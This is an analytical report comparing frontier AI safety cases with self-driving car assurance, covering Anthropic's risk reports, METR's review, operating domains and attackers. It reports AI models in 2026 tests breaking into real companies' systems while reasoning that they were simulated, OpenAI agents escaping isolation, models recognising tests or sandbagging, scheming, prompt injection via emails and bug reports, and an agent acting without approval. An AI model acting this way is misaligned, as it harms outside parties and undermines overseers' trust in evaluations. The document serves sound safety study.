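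The trial measured written plans, and every participant still made critical errors, so a high score does not show that someone could produce a weapon. Anthropic had not repeated the trial for the newer Opus 4.6, so it reused the earlier result. The newer model is probably more helpful, so the old score may understate the risk. This matters less because Opus 4.6 already had the stronger protections.

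Red-teaming can similarly prove that safeguards have a hole, since one successful attack is enough, but a failed search proves little by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that developers also need reasons to trust the search, such as a red team with enough skill and a strong incentive to succeed. Self-driving companies had the same difficulty with uneventful test miles.

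### From frameworks to safety cases

A frontier safety framework covers all of a developer's models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a safety case for each model. The safety case would state its scope (including who can use the model, and with what safeguards), objective, arguments and evidence. It would also have to justify the framework itself. For example, if the framework requires no extra protection below some threshold, the safety case would have to explain why models below it are safe enough.

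In their illustrative sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-10-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could confirm that a model is below this threshold by watching it in use, since the threshold corresponds to an average of one such event every 10 million years. Almost all the confidence would have to come from the argument, as it did in Butler and Finelli's work on flight software.

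The sketch also allows for users finding ways to get more capability from a model after release. It adds a buffer for a year of such improvements, and the developer must write a new safety case once the improvements exceed it. The buffer works much like a safety performance indicator (SPI) in UL 4600, because it sets in advance what would invalidate the old argument.

Buhl and colleagues expected the argument to change as models improved. A developer could argue that a current model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, but for a more dangerous model it would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its abilities to cause harm. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make those later arguments reliably.

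AISI started a programme on safety cases in 2024 for the same reason. It judged that full safety cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible, so it set out to write sketches based on guesses about the missing evidence. For example, AISI might assume that a method for reading a model's internal workings succeeds, then work out what else the developer would have to show. AISI acknowledged that researchers disagreed on basic questions, including whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert their safeguards.

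Anthropic tried the safety case method on its own models in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report on the risk that a deployed Claude model acts against its developer's intentions and contributes to a catastrophe. They wrote it as practice for possible later obligations, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic also published two reviews of the report, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman said the team ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. The team then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine ways the harm could happen.

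### A risk report and its reviewer

The February 2026 *Risk Report* was the first Anthropic published under its new policy. It covers the company's models as a group, including those it uses only internally, and assesses four risks.

| Risk | Main argument | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model working inside an organisation | The model has no dangerous, consistent goals, and Anthropic monitors its use. | Very low but not negligible |
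| Automated research that speeds up dangerous technology | The model isn't capable enough. | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Filters, vetting and security keep dangerous help from attackers. | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | The model isn't capable enough. | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The fear about automated research is that AI could take over most research, including research on AI itself, and speed it up so much that it upsets the balance of power or humans lose control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to do this. The company used AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research would not be close to automating weapons research either.

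Anthropic's tests no longer supported the argument well. Opus 4.6 came close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would show that a model was not as good as an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. That score did not prove that the model was that good, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule it out.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none thought this was more likely than not. They said the model could not manage an ambiguous task for a week and lacked the context to set priorities.

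In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that five of the 16 survey respondents had at first given a different answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then chose the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR (2026) called this a miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it.

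The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". Someone who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%, so even a unanimous result could not support a rating of "very low". The key question also appeared under a heading about capabilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see" within three months, which METR thought might lead staff to understate what the model could do.

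METR also objected that showing full automation is far off does not rule out the danger, because a model that ran all the experiments while humans chose the direction might still speed up AI research enormously. METR thought the early-proxy assumption was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and several months of public use without any credible sign of a field being automated. Its position resembles that of an assessor who rejects a developer's safety case but thinks the car is safe after driving it. Part of METR's evidence became available only after Anthropic had released the model.

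Waymo announced the favourable result of its own audit, but outsiders saw no list of weak claims. METR published a review identifying which parts of Anthropic's argument don't hold up, something the public has not had for any robotaxi company's safety case. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it did not do so or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

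### What do assurance specialists find missing?

Researchers at the University of York, where much of the academic work on safety cases has taken place, think that frontier AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object most strongly to the timing. Frontier AI developers mostly start a safety case when a model is finished, and argue that tests have not found anything dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one check on those decisions.

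A safety case in this sense would begin before training. The developer would list hazards, then record what it did about each one. For example, it might remove dangerous biology from the training data, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Someone would be responsible for accepting any remaining risk, and the work would continue until the model was retired.

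They also found gaps in the published sketches. One used test results as direct support for the claim that a model posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why those results were enough. Another proposal was to review a "risk case" alongside the safety case. But Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and the British defence ministry rejected his proposal.

It is harder to decide what counts as a hazard. Some AI researchers limit safety cases to catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues consider a developer who finds that training has given a model a slightly wrong goal. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only when the possible damage reaches a billion dollars, and who decides. In ISO 26262, a potential source of harm is a hazard from the start, and its severity affects only how much work it requires.

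*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises the habit of judging a model apart from its use. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens doesn't hurt anybody until a person with the intention and the materials uses it. The paper proposes connecting arguments about the model to arguments about the whole system it belongs to, and about who benefits and who bears the risk.

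In one of their examples, nurses in an intensive care unit are supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency a doctor may tell them to give it before the prescription is written. An AI system that refuses to continue without an electronic prescription could delay treatment even if it follows the official procedure, and testing the model alone would not reveal this problem.

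Some of this criticism fits the early sketches better than Anthropic's report, which also discusses training, internal use and monitoring. But the report's section on automated research closely matches the York description, because its only argument is that the finished model isn't capable enough.

AI safety researchers had partly anticipated these objections. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example but noted that safety cases could also inform training decisions, and that some industries start them before development. AISI would presumably reply that the science is too immature for a full safety case. That is a good reason for missing evidence about future models, but a developer can keep a list of hazards and record its decisions without new science.

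Others in AI safety doubt that safety cases are worth having. Feakins and colleagues discuss one critic who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and co-authors worry that a developer could present one convincing argument and then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that this misunderstands safety cases, which require new evidence for as long as the system is in use, but they concede that the frontier AI versions make the misunderstanding easy.

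Habli and colleagues argue that developers who drop the established methods can't appeal to the success of safety cases in other industries. This is logical, but their argument is weakened because they also accept that there is little robust evidence of that success, and that industries mostly adopted safety cases because the approach seemed sensible. The better reason for starting a safety case early is that a developer can still change the data before training, but may have to rely on filters afterwards.

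### Tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR then investigated at OpenAI for six days without payment. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 had taken part in the attack.

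The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in about 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic discovered a fourth in August. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

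| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and took data | Its written reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Its reasoning kept returning to the idea that everything was simulated. |
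| An internal research model | Broke into a company's application | It eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in the same depth. |

Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up more than the models, because the models' reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing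 a task.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of this. The system card for Mythos 5 had described its behaviour as "roughly comparable" to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Nobody had tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. In SOTIF terms, this was an unknown dangerous scenario (Area 3). When Anthropic later built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

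The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February *Risk Report*. When Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage very low in that report, it didn't know that a version of the model had recently broken into real systems. In March, METR (2026) agreed with the rating, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The January case doesn't refute either judgement, since it involved an unfinished model running without its usual safeguards, but it does show that a lack of known incidents is good evidence of safety only if people have looked for them carefully.

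### How does this compare with testing on public roads?

Like Uber's test in Tempe, these Anthropic tests exposed people who had not agreed to take part. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, and Anthropic had removed its cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do. That left Uber relying mainly on the operator's attention and Anthropic relying mainly on a sealed network, and both barriers failed.

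Both companies could also have found warning signs in their own records. Uber's managers rarely watched the videos of their operators. Anthropic had the transcripts of its tests but didn't find the January incident until August. The two affected companies it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions themselves.

Uber chose to test on a public road, whereas Anthropic meant its tests to stay inside a closed environment. Anthropic's failure is therefore more like leaving the gate of a test track open. A separate incident at AISI is closer to a road test because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access when the model took unauthorised actions online. The known damage in Anthropic's cases was to data and computer systems, which is far less serious than Elaine Herzberg's death.

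Anthropic handled disclosure much better than Cruise did. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, published an account a week later and corrected it in September. It also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts and staff. However, US congressman Casar (2026) called the company's answers to his questions "insufficient" and complained that it had not released the logs he had asked for.

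The incidents did change Anthropic's assessment. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". UL 4600 calls for a similar reassessment when events contradict a safety case. But with an SPI, Anthropic would have set the threshold beforehand, and it began looking only after another company's disclosure.

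The August report also revealed a gap in the argument about known biological weapons, which depends on filters. Over eleven months, Anthropic processed 133 million exchanges with contractors without those filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less likely than the general public to include an attacker, but a safety case should list such an exception and explain why it is acceptable.

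The tests had become even less informative by then. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident about an unreleased model than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Outside review would have been especially useful at this point, but the commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have requested a review and had not.

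### Which promises bind developers now?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced the risk reports and rules for outside review. It also dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Critics cited that decision in a public statement in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic thinks the industry should do from what it plans to do itself.

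thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic replaced a fixed rule with an argument that it has to write afresh every three to six months. Safety engineers made a similar change when they moved from fixed lists of methods to safety cases, and for a good reason, since nobody can specify the right safeguards for a model that doesn't exist yet. But a developer that writes the argument can also lower its standard when the old one becomes inconvenient. By 8 July the policy had already reached version 3.4.

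Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start before they have those standards to audit against. Both deadlines come from the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary, so a company that misses them may face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

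California and the European Union have gone further. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) list California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the legal frameworks that deal with loss of control. The EU code comes closer to requiring a safety case. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those who do are expected to give the AI Office a detailed justification of why a model's risks are acceptable and to describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve the same purpose as SPIs if developers make them specific enough to measure.

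California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state now requires robotaxi companies to show that their remaining risk is reasonable, but SB 53 does not require this of large AI developers. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have qualified on that ground.

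## Where does the comparison with frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who disputed the claim that human drivers cause 94% of crashes, made the case for the comparison in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. A chatbot guesses the next word and a self-driving car guesses the next steering input, she argued, and both rely on statistical patterns in earlier data. She drew five lessons from driving:

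- Human error moves from the driver to the programmer.
- Failures are hard to predict. A car can behave differently on the same road as the angle of the sun changes, and a language model can give a different answer if somebody reorders the words of a question.
- A statistical guess is not the same as judgement. In June 2022 a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and the other car hit it.
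- Learned software needs maintenance. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into an articulated bus after estimating its length from ordinary buses and rejecting the correct lidar data.
- One failure can disrupt a whole system. A group of 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection caused a massive traffic jam.

Cummings concluded that regulators should set "reasonable operating boundaries" for systems that use AI and issue permits accordingly.

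Parts of her argument are out of date. She wrote that language models can't cope with missing information, and that one "may give you nonsense" while a self-driving car can kill you. Models have since become far more capable, which weakens her point about judgement. Developers have also built them into agents, programs that use a model to take actions such as running commands, which makes them more like cars.

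Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* rejects the comparison, citing "fundamental differences" between software that puts words together and machines that drive on public roads, where a mistake endangers everyone nearby. Koopman, however, told Autonomous Vehicle International that safety matters for any computer with AI that "can affect the outside world". He was talking mainly about robots, but a coding agent with access to a company's servers would also fit that description.

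In *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, Lee (2024) argues that a productive debate about safety "needs to get specific". He recalls a 2016 survey that asked whether a car might swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle. Neither the Uber crash in Tempe nor the Cruise crash in San Francisco involved such a dilemma. Uber's software kept reclassifying a pedestrian, and Cruise's lost track of one. These crashes are a good reason to study ordinary AI failures closely, though past failures can't show which catastrophes are too far-fetched to worry about.

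### Where the lesson carries over

Nobody can fully specify what a language model should do, just as nobody could fully specify what counts as a pedestrian for an automated car. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn that engineers describe a system's limits in human terms, such as fog or rain, but a neural network also has limits that these terms don't capture. In their example, a recognition network labelled street art on a building as a bus, an error that more tests in fog would not have revealed. They propose probing a network to find out where it works, but are unsure how feasible this is. Language models accept almost any text, so engineers have even less chance of guessing where they will fail.

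The comparison holds only partly for rare failures, because a popular model accumulates use much faster than a fleet of cars accumulates miles. Suppose a model handles 100 million tasks a day (an invented figure). By RAND's formula, three days without a particular failure would show, with 95% confidence, that it happens in no more than about 1 in 100 million tasks. For common kinds of harm, a developer could therefore get from ordinary use the evidence that test miles are too slow to provide, as long as somebody recognises the failure when it happens. But the formula assumes that every task carries the same small chance of failure. A catastrophe that depends on one skilled attacker doesn't fit that assumption, so a developer still can't rule it out by counting uneventful tasks.

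Frequent updates make the lesson stronger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft standard for how banks state what an AI agent may do and how they know that it stays within its limits. In its examples, a statement expires after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or the controls on it change materially. A robotaxi company decides when to change its own software, whereas a bank that rents a model may have to retest its agent because the supplier has released a new version.

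Competition also makes the lesson from automated driving apply more strongly to frontier AI. Cummings warned that, without enough regulation and clear standards, car companies would cut corners to reach the market quickly. A crash tends to hurt the company responsible. Cruise, for example, lost its permits and then its business. An AI developer may escape that penalty if nobody can trace the harm to it, so it has less reason to restrain itself.

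Developers in both fields write their own safety arguments, and the danger of confirmation bias is at least as great in AI as in automated driving. To address this, Hsu and colleagues label the evidence by who tested the system, if anyone did. At the lowest level, nobody runs tests and the bank only states "what we believe we have deployed". At the next level the bank tests its own agent, and at the highest an independent assessor runs the tests. The labels make it harder to pass off a company's own opinion as an outside finding, though they don't make a weak argument stronger.

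### Can a general-purpose model have an operating domain?

A safety case applies only to a particular environment, which greatly weakens the comparison with frontier AI. A robotaxi might drive in one city in good weather, while people use the same language model to write poems, plan experiments and manage servers. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional approach of judging a system in the setting where people will use it. Frontier AI researchers mostly work "upstream", studying what a model could do in any setting, such as evading human control.

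In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed writing an ODD for each use of a general-purpose model. She argued that assessing the model's safety without one is "intractable" because the model has too many applications and therefore too many risks. She noted that aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements and don't try to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose. Her ODDs cover the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that can lead to harm, the groups that might face discrimination, and the assets at stake. A company that used one model in hospitals and in advertising would have to assess the two uses separately.

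*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) defines an operating domain for agents that defend computer networks. The domain specifies which systems an agent may act on, when it may act, what data it may act around, and which responses it may use. In one scenario, an agent detects a server renaming large numbers of files, treats this as ransomware and cuts the server off. The company had in fact approved a bulk data transfer, but nobody had written it into the agent's domain. An operating domain can therefore be as incomplete as any other specification. *SecODD* works through such scenarios on paper and does not measure how well the method works in practice.

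Long tasks also make it harder for an agent to stay within its domain. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) counts an agent's work as compliant only if every step stays within the limits. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying within them at each step, independently of the other steps, it will break them at least once in about 18% of 200-step tasks.

### An operating domain for a coding agent

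Hsu and colleagues include an example domain for an agent that writes software inside a bank. The first two columns below summarise it, and the gaps in the last column are this report's additions.

| Part of the domain | What it states | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Certain internal services, with their code, tests and issue tracker | Customer-facing programs that share some of the same code |
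| Allowed actions | Read code, run tests, draft code and propose changes | What the new code does when a test runs it |
| Forbidden actions | Merge or deploy code, change access controls or the build system, read secrets | Indirect routes, such as new code that later copies a password into a log |
| Controls | A person approves every merge, the agent has limited credentials, and the system logs its actions | Whether that person reads the code carefully |
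| Expiry | One month, or any material change to the model, tools or controls | A gradual change in what employees ask the agent to do |

Even running tests can cause harm, because the agent may have written the code that the tests execute. That code could delete files or send data over the network unless something on the machine prevents it. None of the three controls in the example prevents this, although the draft's longer catalogue includes isolating the machine and restricting its network access.

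The agent also reads text that strangers may have written. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) includes EchoLeak, a case in which attackers could exploit the Copilot assistant through an email that the user never clicked on. A bug report in the bank's issue tracker could similarly carry hidden instructions, and the agent is allowed to read bug reports.

People who approve an AI agent's work can lapse in attention, as safety drivers can. Stripe reports that each week it merges more than 1,300 agent-written changes that humans have reviewed. To illustrate with invented rates, if a company reviewed 1,300 proposals a week, 1 in 100 had a serious flaw, and reviewers caught nine in ten of those, it would still merge about one seriously flawed change a week. Hsu and colleagues suggest inserting deliberately wrong proposals to measure how many reviewers catch. They would also classify an agent as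 more autonomous than its settings suggest if the logs show that people approve almost everything automatically.

The domain also applies only to this bank's agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classifies command-line coding agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose, because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. The model's developer can't write a detailed domain for every customer, and a customer can't examine the model's training. Neither can therefore write the whole safety case alone.

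Even with these gaps, the domain is useful, and some of its limits are easier to enforce for an AI agent than for a car. A bank can give an agent credentials that don't allow it to merge code, whereas a robotaxi operator can't control the weather. The bank still has to check that the credentials match the policy. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, for example, there was internet access even though the instructions said there wasn't.

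### Attackers look for the rare failure

SOTIF leaves out deliberate attacks, and Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate. Khlaaf explains that safety protects the world from the system, while security protects the system from people who want to harm it. Misuse of a frontier model involves both, because an attacker manipulates the system to harm somebody else.

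Attackers reverse the usual reasoning about rare triggering conditions. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an ordinary user will probably never find one that does. An attacker who tries 10,000 wordings, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of working, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how well the safeguards resist a determined person.

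The best answer is to limit uses and users, for example by blocking certain subjects for the general public and opening them to vetted laboratories. This is harder to enforce than an ODD for a car, because a car can measure rain, but a question about viruses doesn't show whether the person asking works on vaccines. Identity checks help, but they shut out some honest researchers, and an attacker may steal a researcher's account. Kang and colleagues add that attackers can target the logs and safeguards, so the evidence in a safety case needs protection too.

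### What should an AI model be safer than?

Robotaxi companies can compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, although Koopman and Widen point out that even this baseline is hard to establish. Some AI work allows a similar comparison. For example, a bank could compare how often AI agents and human programmers introduce serious flaws into its software. But some other risks, such as a model helping strangers build biological weapons, have no human baseline.

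Developers instead compare the risk with and without the model. For example, Habli and colleagues quote a Google DeepMind threshold for a model that significantly helps a non-expert cause severe harm "compared to other means". This comparison is a reasonable substitute, and Anthropic's trial with and without Claude shows that researchers can measure part of the difference in risk.

The answer depends on what counts as other means. Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of success by a tenth compared with the models already available. Every developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, but after ten releases the chance would be 2.6 times as high as at the start. A fixed comparison, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would avoid this problem but get harder to measure as fewer people worked without AI. The lack of a stable baseline therefore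 weakens the lesson from driving, most of all for catastrophic misuse.

### Tests that a model may recognise

The car industry has already encountered software that behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. This became public in 2015, after researchers measured the cars' exhaust on the road. A frontier model may mislead its testers without anyone programming it to, if it picks up signs that a task is artificial and acts more cautiously than it would in real use.

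Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a dangerous action. RAND's formula then gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on its rate of dangerous actions. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 300 count, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. Developers don't know what share of the tests the model recognised, so they don't know which bound applies.

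The same doubt applies to evidence that a model has improved. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. That drop might come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

Hsu and colleagues propose a shared set of hidden test scenarios that changes regularly. This stops developers from training a model on the answers, but the model can still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. They list as an open question how to keep benchmarks trustworthy when agents recognise them. Developers could also replay real tasks with the consequences removed, much as Waymo replays recorded drives, though a model might notice that too. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. Some of the models in the 2026 break-ins treated real companies as part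 of an exercise.

Of all the differences, this one most weakens the case for testing before release. A robotaxi may respond differently to a dummy and a person, but engineers have no reason to suspect that it does so to pass the test.

### Harm that is hard to see

A driver notices when a car brakes for no reason. According to Cummings, NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about this "phantom braking", even though the cause was still unknown. But someone whose loan application an AI agent wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake. Kang and colleagues add that the harm from a network-defence agent can spread across the systems of several companies, each with its own suppliers, so it is difficult to work out who was responsible.

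For monitoring after release, Kang and colleagues recommend logs that the agent can't rewrite and that link every command to the exact model, instructions and policy behind it. With such logs, investigators could reconstruct a known incident about as well as the NTSB reconstructed the Tempe crash. But keeping logs doesn't ensure that anyone notices an incident, and at least two of the companies in the 2026 break-ins had not noticed the break-ins.

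Public incident records can help developers learn from one another. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates attacks from failures that happened without an attacker, and it classifies agents by the authority they exercised, regardless of how they were advertised. In one case, a coding agent made by Replit issued several consequential commands without approval for each, within a task the user had delegated. But a registry of disclosed incidents can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many tasks the agents completed. Hidden harm therefore weakens the lesson from UL 4600's safety performance indicators (SPIs), which work only if developers can detect the events being counted.

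### Losses too large to learn from

RAND's case for early release assumed that developers could learn from experience, as Uber did after the Tempe crash. Developers couldn't count on a chance to correct their mistakes if an AI failure could kill millions of people or leave humans unable to regain control. These risks are a reason to delay release until there is strong evidence that the system is safe. Learning from limited use still makes sense for smaller harms.

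Ordinary risk assessment also works poorly for losses on this scale. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, so even a negligible probability would make the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when the cost of further precautions would grossly exceed their benefit. But if the loss is infinite, no precaution is too expensive. The principle works only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss or decided what probability is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to do either.

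For now, AI developers can avoid some of this difficulty by arguing that a model isn't capable of causing the catastrophe. Robotaxi companies could never argue this, because any car heavy enough to carry passengers can kill a pedestrian. It is the most reassuring argument AI developers currently have, but a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly and seem weaker than it is.
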